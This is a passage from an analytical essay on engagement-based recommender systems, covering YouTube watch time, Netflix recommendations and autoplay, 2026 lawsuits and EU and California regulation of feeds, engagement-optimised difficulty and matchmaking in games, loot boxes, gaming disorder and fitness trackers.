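The Twitter audit also offers a little support for personalisation. Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than the newest posts, even though they wanted its political posts less than the newest political posts. They must therefore have preferred its non-political posts.

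## Video: time spent as the measure

A headline alone can give a reader what she wants, but people have to spend time on a video to get anything from it, so time spent looks like a natural measure of a video's value to its viewers. Video services nevertheless began with simpler measures. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, gives the company's account of its move from clicks to watch time. When YouTube relied on clicks, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might open a video that seemed to show them and find a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The click still counted as a success. YouTube started to use watch time instead in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company kept the change because it thought viewers would get more from the videos they did watch.

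An invented example shows how such a search scores on each measure. The last column includes watch time only if the viewer would give the video four or five stars out of five.

| Video | Chance of a click | Average time watched | Watch time per showing | Chance of 4 or 5 stars | Highly rated watch time per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading "highlights", 5 minutes | 15% | 20 seconds | 3 seconds | 5% | 0.15 seconds |
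| Real highlights, 3 minutes | 10% | 150 seconds | 15 seconds | 90% | 13.5 seconds |
| Discussion of the match, 60 minutes | 6% | 600 seconds | 36 seconds | 30% | 10.8 seconds |

A recommender might have three videos to rank for a viewer who wants highlights: the highlights, an hour-long discussion and a misleading video. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first. Ranking by watch time puts it last, because people leave as soon as they see what it is. But watch time also puts the discussion above the highlights, even though most people stop watching the discussion early. A dull long video can collect more minutes than a short one that answers the viewer's question completely, so creators have a reason to pad their videos.

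An operator could correct for length by ranking videos by the share of each one that people watch. The highlights would then score 83% and the discussion 17%. However, a ten-second joke would rank above both, since almost everyone who starts it reaches the end.

### How YouTube built watch time into its ranking

Covington, Adams and Sargin, three Google engineers, describe the method in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). An ordinary click model learns the odds of a click, which are the number of showings with a click divided by the number without one. In YouTube's version, a showing without a click still counts as 1, but a showing with a click counts as the amount of time the viewer then watched. The model therefore learns

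odds = total watch time / number of showings without a click

If a video appears 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks, each followed by four minutes of viewing, then weighting each click by the minutes watched gives odds of 200/950, or about 0.21. The true average watch time is 0.20 minutes per showing. The two figures are close because most showings get no click, so the engineers could make a click model predict watch time just by changing the weights in its training data.

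Watch time still doesn't show whether viewers are glad they watched or regret it. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewings get no rating, so the company trained a model on the survey responses to predict the missing ratings. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, a 2019 paper by Zhao and other Google researchers, describes a ranking system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. Engineers set by hand how much weight each prediction gets.

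In the table, the ratings put the highlights back in first place, but longer videos still have an advantage. If the discussion's chance of a high rating rose from 30% to 40%, it would score 14.4 and win again, though viewers would still be less than half as likely to rate it highly as the highlights. Surveys also have gaps, since someone who leaves a video after ten seconds may never see the question, and a rating given straight afterwards records only momentary enjoyment. Goodrow says that YouTube holds back some survey answers to test the model's predictions. This shows whether the model predicts people's answers, but not whether those answers reflect how much viewers benefit.

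### How much Netflix's recommendations add

Time spent and number of plays also can't show how much viewing is due to the recommender system, since people would have watched something without it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates this effect at Netflix, where nearly all its authors work.

They assume that each user watches one title a day or none. The appeal of a title, u, is the match between the title and the user's tastes, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently the home page displays it. The probability that the user picks title j is

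P(j) = exp(uⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(uₖ))

where the sum covers every title in the catalogue and the 1 stands for watching nothing on Netflix. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million Americans, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from.

The main difficulty is that Netflix recommends a film to people who were likely to watch it anyway. The system's choices are partly random because it tries out titles to learn about them, and the researchers used this randomness to separate the effect of a recommendation from viewers' taste. They then checked the model against a five-week experiment in which eight groups, each of about a million users, saw more titles of certain kinds and fewer of others. The predicted shifts in viewing between titles correlated with the actual shifts at 0.86.

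They used the fitted model to simulate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. Concentration in the table is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing. It rises as people watch fewer different titles.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, roughly the method of 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

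Engagement here means the probability that a user watches anything on a given day, not the number of hours watched. Someone who now watches on 50 days out of 100 would watch on about 42 if recommendations were random. Most viewing would therefore continue, partly because people could still search and continue a series they had started. The researchers think the true losses would be larger, since users would come to trust bad recommendations less.

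The gain in variety is evidence that personalisation does more for users than keep them watching. It spreads viewing over many more titles than a list of hits does, and moderately popular titles gain most. These appeal strongly to particular groups of people who might not find them on their own.

The study also compares people who are recommended a title with average users who aren't. The first group is far more likely to watch it, but 51.3% of the difference exists because the recommender picks people who were already more likely to watch that title. Another 41.9% exists because recommendations affect those people more than others, and only 6.8% is the effect of recommending a title to an average user. A service that credited its recommender with every play that began from a recommendation would greatly overstate the recommender's influence.

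The researchers decline to say how much this benefits Netflix's users. Their bonus combines all the effects of a recommendation into a single number. A recommendation may tell a viewer that a film exists, or that it will probably suit her, and either would usually help her. But the bonus would be just as large if the recommendation caught her at a weak moment and kept her from going to bed. The 16% is therefore an estimate of what recommendations are worth to the company, not to its users.

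### Switching off autoplay

The selector's choice of titles is only one reason people keep watching. When a Netflix episode ends, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. In theory, this lengthens sessions by removing a moment for reflection. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested this on 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly chose 38 to turn it off for 10 to 17 days, while the other 38 kept it on. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, including six months of earlier viewing for comparison.

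People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Before the experiment, participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day and 56 minutes a session. Without autoplay, pauses between episodes grew by about 24 seconds, but the time between sessions did not detectably change. This suggests that autoplay affects when people stop watching more than how often they start.

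However, both groups watched more during the experiment than before it, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix. The 21-minute difference therefore means that viewing rose by less without autoplay, rather than fell below its usual level. Sessions did become shorter for people without autoplay, while those in the control group stayed about the same. With 38 people in each group and at most 17 days, the exact numbers are uncertain, and viewers who find the setting inconvenient might adapt over a few months.

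It is also unclear how many of the lost minutes participants wanted. Before the experiment, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. But 62% disagreed with statements in favour of autoplay, even though all of them had it on. Some used Netflix to fall asleep or as background noise while crocheting. Autoplay is convenient for them, but they may not be watching during some of the time it adds. After the experiment, participants disagreed about whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

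### Subscriptions and advertising

An extra hour of viewing is worth different amounts to different services. A service funded by advertising can sell more ads with each additional video, so it earns money from a session even if the viewer regrets it. A subscriber pays Netflix the same fee whether she watches for two hours a month or sixty. Netflix mainly needs her to think the subscription is worth keeping, because she can cancel if she is bored or annoyed.

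A subscription service has less reason than one funded by advertising to prolong any one evening of viewing, but the difference is smaller than it seems. Netflix treats engagement as a predictor of who will stay, and its staff put a high monetary value on the gains from better recommendations. Netflix also has autoplay on by default. Viewers could not turn it off in their account settings until 2020, and at the time of the experiment they still had to open those settings in a web browser, though 92% of participants usually watched on a television. Since 2022 Netflix has also sold a cheaper plan with advertisements, and YouTube has paying subscribers. A company's source of income affects how much it gains from compulsive use, but not whether its design causes that use.

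### The Los Angeles verdict

Lawyers and regulators have now tested that claim about design several times. On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles decided in favour of a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She argued that the design of both platforms had made her use them compulsively and contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms, knew of possible harm to minors and failed to warn users adequately.

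The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, because it found "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million as punishment. Meta's share is 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's is $1.8 million. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. This was a civil case about negligence and failure to warn, not a criminal trial, although Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) calls the companies "guilty" and their platforms "defective products".

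The plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting children and teenagers. According to one, Free Press Journal reports, the company had to "bring them in as tweens" to win with teenagers. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. The documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew it had them, but much weaker evidence that the design made anyone use the app compulsively. Children may also return to an app because their friends are on it.

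Defence lawyers questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and blamed the plaintiff's troubles on alleged verbal and physical abuse by her parents, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial*. Meta says teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google, which owns YouTube, says YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

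The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Meta then appealed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports, and YouTube had also appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

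Separately, Meta settled in August with a group of states that had accused it of harming young users. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that the settlement could cost $17.1 billion by New York's count, or about $18 billion by Meta's. Part of that amount depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments, and neither had joined by early November. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and the option of a feed without algorithmic ranking. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether the design caused the harm.

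### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission is investigating TikTok under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings on endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system". According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly rewarding users with new content shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission criticises TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and considers the app's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss.

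In November the European Commission turned to the system that selects TikTok's videos. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more of them. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials believe this was the first enforcement action anywhere aimed at a major platform's engagement-based ranking. The officials focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". One such video may be harmless, but they argue that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health.

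Unlike the political kind, these "rabbit holes" need not become more extreme, since the Commission objects to the repetition itself.

According to the Commission's findings, if a TikTok user presses "not interested" but has watched such videos for a long time, viewing time tends to outweigh the request, as Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* explains. Someone who tells TikTok she wants fewer videos about dieting may therefore keep getting them if she can't look away from them. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations and rely more on what users explicitly ask for.

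Removing viewing time as a signal would be a drastic remedy. TikTok plays videos without waiting for a click, and most users rarely press any button, so viewing time is its most plentiful evidence of what they like. Without it, the feed might learn mainly from the minority who like and comment. A milder rule would keep using viewing time but let a clear "not interested" override it.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok says the November findings contain fundamentally inaccurate statements and misrepresent how the platform works, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026). Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can inspect the file and reply. The Commission can fine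 TikTok only if it confirms a breach, and the fine can be up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

Outsiders can't yet judge the evidence properly. Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, but that officials keep their testing methods secret so platforms can't game them. The alleged breach is also narrower than the headlines imply. The Commission must show that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk properly, which is easier than showing that the feed made particular people ill.

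### California's SB 976

California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised with data about them, unless a parent agrees. Google, Meta and TikTok argue that this violates the First Amendment because arranging other people's posts involves editorial judgement and is therefore speech. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* quotes his order, which compares the feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In Davila's view, a program that responds to what users do is not expressing the company's opinions.

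A mirror is a poor description of a feed because the operator chooses the feed's weights, and the same user would see a different feed if the operator chose others. Mondaq also notes that the judge did not focus on the many steps and factors in these programs. But choosing weights is not necessarily speech. An operator that picks whichever weights keep people watching longest has made a business decision and may have no view about the resulting videos.

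Companies can defend their feeds against the charge of manipulation by saying that they merely give people what they want. To win First Amendment protection, though, they have to stress their own judgement about what people should see. Both claims can be partly true, but the more a company insists that its feed expresses its own choices, the harder it is to present the results as the user's choices.

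On 21 August, Davila again refused to pause California's law on algorithms for children (Field, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, will probably hear the case next spring, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

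A stricter law, AB 1709, is due to ban personalised feeds and autoplay for anyone under 16 from 1 January 2027, even with a parent's approval. The three companies sued over it on 4 November. On 3 December the state's lawyers told a judge that California would not voluntarily delay the law (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*). The August rulings on SB 976 concern which feeds the Constitution protects, so they are not evidence on whether feeds make children use them compulsively.

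### When liability for design becomes liability for speech

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff in Los Angeles avoided this defence by suing over features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. In August the Ninth Circuit declined to hear an early appeal by Meta in related federal cases. It said that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

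Civil-liberties groups worry that design can't be kept separate from speech. Nobody would get hooked on an endless feed of paint drying, so the harm attributed to a design depends on what the videos contain. A jury that punishes a company because its feed showed a girl too many videos about dieting is in effect punishing it for those videos, even if each was lawful. A cautious operator might respond by hiding anything sad, including posts by people who have recovered from an eating disorder and want to help others. The Los Angeles Times reports that during the Los Angeles trial, the defence repeatedly objected that the questioning was straying into content.

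Young users' own rights are also at stake. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation argue that SB 976 stops teenagers from receiving other users' speech through recommendations unless their parents agree. TikTok gives the example of a mother who has set a 30-minute limit for her 15-year-old daughter and thinks a personalised feed of musicians and science teachers is good for her. Under AB 1709, the mother could not choose that feed for her daughter.

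The strength of the objection depends on which feature is regulated. A rule against autoplay applies equally to a sermon and a dieting video, and the Netflix experiment measured autoplay's effect regardless of what people watched. A duty to show fewer videos about sadness requires someone to decide which videos are about sadness. A ban on personalised feeds falls in between, because it names no topic but still affects which speakers people find. Speakers without a large following have the most to lose from such a ban.

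Lawmakers could avoid the problem by regulating harm directly, but courts have found that too vague. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of another California law that forbade companies to use children's data in ways materially detrimental to the children. Johnson (2026) writes in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court thought it unclear whether this covered lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. Johnson, who advises a group that supports such laws, sees the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions as encouraging overall. But the ruling gives legislators a reason to ban particular, definable features instead of requiring services to benefit their users, since they can't define that benefit.

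### What a verdict can establish about cause

An experiment can show that a feature changes behaviour on average, but not whether it harmed a particular person. A jury must decide whether a company's conduct contributed to one person's harm, without knowing how she would have grown up without Instagram. The Los Angeles jurors had to find only that negligence was a "substantial factor", which leaves room for other causes, including problems at home. Because this was an American civil case, they only had to consider that more likely than not.

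The verdict also doesn't show how much the recommender itself contributed to the plaintiff's harm. For years she had used two services that combined recommendations, autoplay, notifications, likes and an endless feed. She described getting an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications, neither of which is a recommendation. Removing only the personalised ranking might have helped her a great deal or hardly at all. She also wasn't a randomly chosen user. The court and the parties treat such early trials as test cases for many others, but even a series of wins would come from people who had suffered enough to sue.

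A trial is much better at establishing what companies knew and did. Lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which outside researchers can't. If a company's own tests had shown that a feature made children stay up at night, jurors could rely on those tests as well as on the plaintiff's memory.

TikTok may have such data. Martin writes that a 16-year-old boy killed himself in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. His death can't show what the changes would have done for him. But if TikTok assigned users to the group at random, it could compare millions of people with and without the changes to see whether less repetition reduced night-time use or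 searches for help.

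## Games: when engagement is what the user came for

People usually start a game because they want to be absorbed in it, and an hour that passes unnoticed may be just what they hoped for, whereas someone who spends an evening on autoplay may have wanted to watch only one episode. Engagement is part of a game's benefit, so a long session is stronger evidence that a game is good for the user than a long visit is for a news feed.

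Even in games, engagement can differ from what the player wants. She may regret playing for the last three hours of a night, or spend money she had not meant to spend. She may also care about things that playing time does not measure, such as winning fairly. If she is proud of finally beating a rival, her pride depends on a belief about how hard the contest was. If a program arranged the win, that belief is partly false, even if she never finds out.

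A selector can do more in a game than in a feed because it can change the item itself. It can set the difficulty, pick the opponents, time the rewards and choose the offers in the game's shop, while a store's selector suggests which game to play next. These choices rely on player modelling, which means predicting what a player will do from her past moves, results, pauses and purchases. Often the goal is to predict whether she is about to stop playing. Burr and colleagues mention developers who monitor players' attention and adjust a game just before they lose interest, probably so that they keep playing until they reach the parts that cost money.

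### Choosing a path through the levels

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) used in a mobile puzzle game. Players swap coloured pieces to line up three of a kind. The game has more than 200 levels, and players have to pass each one to unlock the next.

The system describes a player's position by her level and how many times she has tried it. After each round she wins and moves up, loses and tries again, or quits, which here means not playing for seven days. Records of earlier players give the chance of quitting at every position. The expected number of rounds she will play from any position is then

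R = 1 + w(1 − a)N + (1 − w)(1 − b)T

where w is her chance of winning this round, a and b are her chances of quitting after a win and after a loss, N is the expected number of rounds from the next level, and T is the number from another try at this one. The program starts at the end of the game and works backwards, choosing at each position the w that makes R largest, within the limits the level allows.

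Because R changes linearly with w, the best choice is always the easiest or the hardest board available, unless the two tie. Suppose, with invented values, that N = 50 and T = 52, where T is larger because a player who tries again still has this level to finish. If 2% of players quit after a win and 3% after a loss, a win leads to 49 more rounds on average and a loss to 50.4, so the program picks the hardest board. After a dozen failures, 10% might quit after another loss, which would then lead to only 46.8 more rounds, so the program picks the easiest board. The program therefore helps players who are close to giving up, but slows the progress of players who will put up with losing. Xue and colleagues chose the number of rounds as the goal partly so that the program would not rush everyone to the end.

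Each level has 100 starting arrangements of the pieces, and the program controls difficulty by choosing among them. At one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest arrangement and 15% with the hardest. Players can't tell whether they have an easy or hard arrangement. EA's researchers wanted to keep this hidden because visible help would spoil the sense of accomplishment.

EA tested the system on real players for about six months, against a control group with randomly chosen boards. Rounds played rose by between 4.4% and 7.9%, depending on the phase of the test and the type of phone, and playing time rose by between 4.4% and 9.0%. Revenue did not change significantly. The results do not measure whether people enjoyed the game more. EA also obtained a US patent on adjusting difficulty in this way, which Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarises. In 2020 players sued EA,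 alleging that it used such technology in its football games to sell more packs of virtual players. They dropped the case in 2021 after EA gave them technical information and access to its engineers. EA denies using the technology in those games' Ultimate Team modes.

### Easier boards and paywalls

A later experiment did find an effect on spending. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses another company's test on about 330,000 players of a similar puzzle game. All had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, which the company took as a sign that they might leave. The company gave a randomly chosen group easier boards, with more pieces of the same colour side by side, and the boards were easiest for those who had been playing least.

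On the first day, the share of rounds that players won rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who came back the next day rose from 29.5% to 32.2%. Over the following month, players with easier boards played about ten more rounds each than the control group, an increase of roughly 20%.

Players with easier boards spent more in total, although the company had expected to lose sales because stuck players buy extras that make a level easier. They were less likely to use extras in any single round, but they played more rounds. They were also more willing to pay at the game's "gates", which come every 20 levels from level 40 and make players either wait five days or pay the equivalent of a dollar. Those who had been making good progress were keener to continue.

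Players may spend more without valuing the game more, because the company created both the wait and the momentum that makes waiting unpleasant. The company does state the price of skipping the wait openly, though, and a dollar is not much for a game someone enjoys.

### Pairing players so that fewer quit

In games between people, difficulty depends on the opponent. Most matchmaking programs pair players of similar skill on the assumption that close contests are the most enjoyable. *EOMM*, short for "engagement optimized matchmaking" (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), is another paper from EA. It proposed pairing players so that as few as possible quit.

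Recent results affect quitting. In one EA game, 5.1% of players stopped for at least a week after three losses in a row, and 3.7% after three wins. After two losses followed by a win, the figure was under 3%. EOMM uses such patterns in three steps:

1. A skill model predicts the chances of a win, loss or draw for every possible pair of waiting players.
2. A second model predicts how likely each player is to quit after each result, given her recent matches.
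3. The program adds up the two players' risks for every pair and finds the set of pairs with the lowest total.

In an invented example, four players play a game with no draws. Ana and Ben are strong players of equal skill, and each has just lost twice. Cam and Dee are weak players of equal skill, and each has just won twice. Ana and Ben each have a 2% chance of quitting after a win and a 10% chance after another loss. For Cam and Dee, the chances are 4% after another win and 6% after a loss. A strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time.

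| Pairing | Quitting risk, Ana and Ben | Quitting risk, Cam and Dee | Expected quits per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben and Cam–Dee | 6% each | 5% each | 22 |
| Ana–Cam and Ben–Dee | 3.6% each | 5.6% each | 18.4 |

The fairest pairing gives everyone an even chance of winning, but either Ana or Ben is certain to lose a third time. EOMM would choose the second pairing (or the equivalent, Ana–Dee and Ben–Cam). This lowers Cam's and Dee's chances of winning from 50% to 20%, and nobody tells them why.

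Chen and colleagues also show that if quitting depended only on the next result, and draws made people quit more than wins and losses did on average, equal-skill pairing would be the worst method because it aims for draws. This hardly applies to the game they studied, where about 20% of matches were draws regardless of the skill gap. EOMM can reduce quitting there because the same loss is more likely to make some players quit than others.

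The reported gains come from a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. In a pool of 500 waiting players, an average of 261.2 played again within eight hours with EOMM, compared with 259.2 with skill-based pairing. The average gain was about 0.7% across pools of 200 to 500, but skill-based pairing did better in a pool of 100. Chen and colleagues calculate that a 0.7% gain would grow to 15% over 20 rounds, but this assumes every round adds the same advantage.

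Even the worst pairing the program could find kept 258.2 of 500 players, so the choice of opponent made little difference in any one round. The simulation used the same model to pick the pairs and to determine who quit, so it can't show that real players would behave as predicted. According to the paper, an operator could pursue another goal, such as spending, instead of keeping players from quitting.

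A newer study in *Management Science* presents a matchmaking method that plans a series of matches instead of one round. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) reports that the method raised engagement by 4% to 6% over skill-based pairing in an analysis of 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess. This gain also comes from a model applied to match data. The study also found that letting people pay for an advantage can increase overall engagement under certain conditions, by changing how skill is spread among players, though those who keep losing to people who spend more might not think the game has improved.

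### What Call of Duty's publisher has disclosed

The best public evidence on real matchmaking comes from Activision, the publisher of the shooting game Call of Duty. Its *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes a system that puts connection quality and waiting time first and treats skill as one of several further factors.

*Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (Video Games Chronicle, 2024) reports that in early 2024 Activision loosened skill matching for half of its North American Modern Warfare III players without telling them. After a month, the less skilled 90% of those players were less likely to return within two weeks than similar players in the control group, while the most skilled 10% were more likely to return. About 80% of players quit matches more often, and one-sided matches became more common at every skill level. Activision admits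 that the effect on returns may look small but expects it to compound, because if the weakest players leave, the next weakest become the ones who lose all the time.

Matching skill more tightly had the opposite effects. Quitting fell for 90% of players, but the best players had a worse time, and Call of Duty (2024) announced that the change would not become standard. An operator that considered only how many players quit less would presumably have adopted the change. Matchmaking divides a limited supply of wins, so no setting is best for everyone, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the top players' enjoyment.

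Activision also surveys players about fun, and found that they quit more when they report having less fun. Quitting is therefore a better proxy for enjoyment in this game than a click is in a feed. A player can judge a match while playing it and leave a bad one in seconds.

Black Ops 7 used more open matchmaking until a new system replaced it in July 2026. PCGamesN's *Modern Warfare 4 reopens the skill-based matchmaking can of worms* gives the developers' figures from August. Under open matchmaking, quit rates were 32.7% higher for 80% of players, who also gave 59.2% more "not fun" ratings. After the change, quit rates fell in every skill group, and by 41% for more than half of players. But the new system also balances teams better and keeps matches full, so the drop is not all due to skill matching. The developers planned to offer both kinds in the test version of Modern Warfare 4. An open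 choice lets players show which kind they prefer, which a secret test does not.

### Is hidden help good for the player?

A designer can reply that adjusting difficulty often just makes a game better, since any fixed level of difficulty will bore some people and defeat others. EA's designers also used their system's recommendations to find levels that were too hard for most players, and made those levels easier for everyone. In the experiment with easier boards, people who had been drifting away chose to come back.

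This seems right for many puzzle games. The boards were already random, so no player is deprived of a particular board, and a player's success harms nobody. A contest is different because arranging for one person to win makes another lose, and both may believe the program was designed to be fair.

Better retention also does not prove that players have a better experience. In *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, Guo, Thawonmas and Ren reviewed the research and found mixed results for players' experience. They think the field relies too heavily on the theory of "flow", the absorbed state that people reach when a challenge matches their skill. EA's formula does not aim for that match. It gives a patient player the hardest board because her failures add rounds, and it counts those rounds the same whether she finds the struggle satisfying or tedious.

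An operator could test the objection about secrecy by telling players how the system works and asking whether they still value their wins.

### Suggesting the next game

Stores face the same problem when they recommend games. Since 2020, Valve's store Steam has offered a recommender that learns from which games people play and for how long. Playing time is a better signal than a purchase, since many people buy games they never start, but it favours long games, just as watch time favours long videos.

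Roblox is a platform where users create games for one another, and many of its players are children. Its guidance for developers has listed several signals that affect a game's place on the home page, including how often people start a game after seeing it, how much they play over the following week and how much they spend. Rewarding spending gives developers a reason to sell more inside their games, and Roblox takes a share of the sales. There is much less public evidence about what these rankings do for players than about what matchmaking does for them.

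### Random rewards and timed offers

Many games sell "loot boxes", which contain a random prize, so buying one is like buying a lottery ticket. Surveys have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more severe gambling problems. We can't tell from this correlation whether loot boxes encourage problem gambling or attract people who already gamble too much.

Spending in free games comes from a small minority of players. In the game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, over 99% of the players who left within their first 28 days had spent nothing, and only 4.1% of those who stayed longer had spent any money during those 28 days. A program that selects offers to increase revenue may therefore concentrate on the few people who respond to them, and its records don't distinguish a wealthy enthusiast from someone who can't stop spending.

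Regulators disagree about whether loot boxes are gambling. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes in several games broke the law. The Netherlands' highest administrative court overturned a €10 million fine against EA in 2022 because it did not consider the packs in EA's football game a separate game of chance.

Other cases rest on consumer law:

- In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, would pay $245 million over designs that led players to make unwanted purchases, such as confusing buttons.
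- In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic about €1.1 million for pressuring children to buy, partly through misleading countdown timers.
- In January 2025 the publisher of Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million to settle the Commission's claims that it had misled players about the odds and cost of prizes. It also agreed not to sell loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent.

A countdown timer on an offer is deceptive, rather than just a nudge, if the offer continues after the timer runs out. These cases show that money spent in a game can be a poor sign of what a player wanted, since some of the purchases were accidents. They are not evidence that a learning program singled out vulnerable players, because staff designed the buttons, timers and odds.

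### Gaming disorder

The World Health Organization included gaming disorder in ICD-11, the edition of its classification of diseases that took effect in 2022. To be diagnosed, a person must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and keep playing or play more despite negative consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life, for example at school, at work or in the family, and normally must last at least 12 months. The criteria set no limit on hours, so someone who plays 30 hours a week and is doing well does not have the disorder.

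Estimates of how common gaming disorder is depend heavily on the questionnaire and the sample. Matthew Stevens and colleagues pooled 53 studies in 2021 and estimated that about 3% of people worldwide have it, or about 2% when they counted only studies with better sampling. In 2017, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues applied a related set of criteria from American psychiatry to large surveys and found that between 0.3% and 1% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis.

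Researchers argued over gaming disorder before the World Health Organization adopted it as a diagnosis. Espen Aarseth and other scholars objected that the research was of low quality, that the criteria borrowed too much from those for drug and gambling addiction, and that the label could stigmatise millions of healthy players. Some also suspect that heavy gaming is often a way of coping with depression or anxiety, in which case treating the gaming would miss the cause. Clinicians who supported the diagnosis replied that patients were already asking for help, and that requiring serious impairment excludes players who are only enthusiastic. Both sides could be right if the disorder is real but rare and loose questionnaires overstate how common it is.

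For most people, playing more does not seem to do much harm or good. Matti Vuorre and colleagues (2022) followed almost 39,000 players of seven games for six weeks, using playing times supplied by the publishers, and found that playing time had little or no effect on well-being. A small group could still be badly affected without changing the average much, and six weeks may be too short to detect slower effects.

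The diagnosis describes a person rather than a product, so even an accurate count of cases would not show how many a selector had caused. An operator also cannot diagnose anyone from engagement data, which may show that someone plays until four every morning but not whether she works nights or has stopped going to school.

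## Fitness devices: when the user has stated a goal

Owners of fitness trackers often state a goal, such as 8,000 steps a day or an 11:15 bedtime, which users of feeds and games rarely do. The device can also measure their progress, so its maker can reward a selector for steps or hours of sleep instead of treating app use as a sign of benefit.

The selector can choose whether to send the user a message, which one to send and when. It may also set her daily target and choose whether to compare her with her own past, her friends or strangers. Burr and colleagues mention a tracker that works out the best time to remind a user of a bedtime she has already committed to. The reminder is a nudge, but it helps her keep to her own decision.

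Even when a user has stated a goal, her use of the device, the number it measures, and her health may not improve together. She may wear a tracker every day and walk no more than before. Her step count may rise only because she now wears the tracker on walks she used to take without it. Or she may actually walk more while her blood pressure stays the same.

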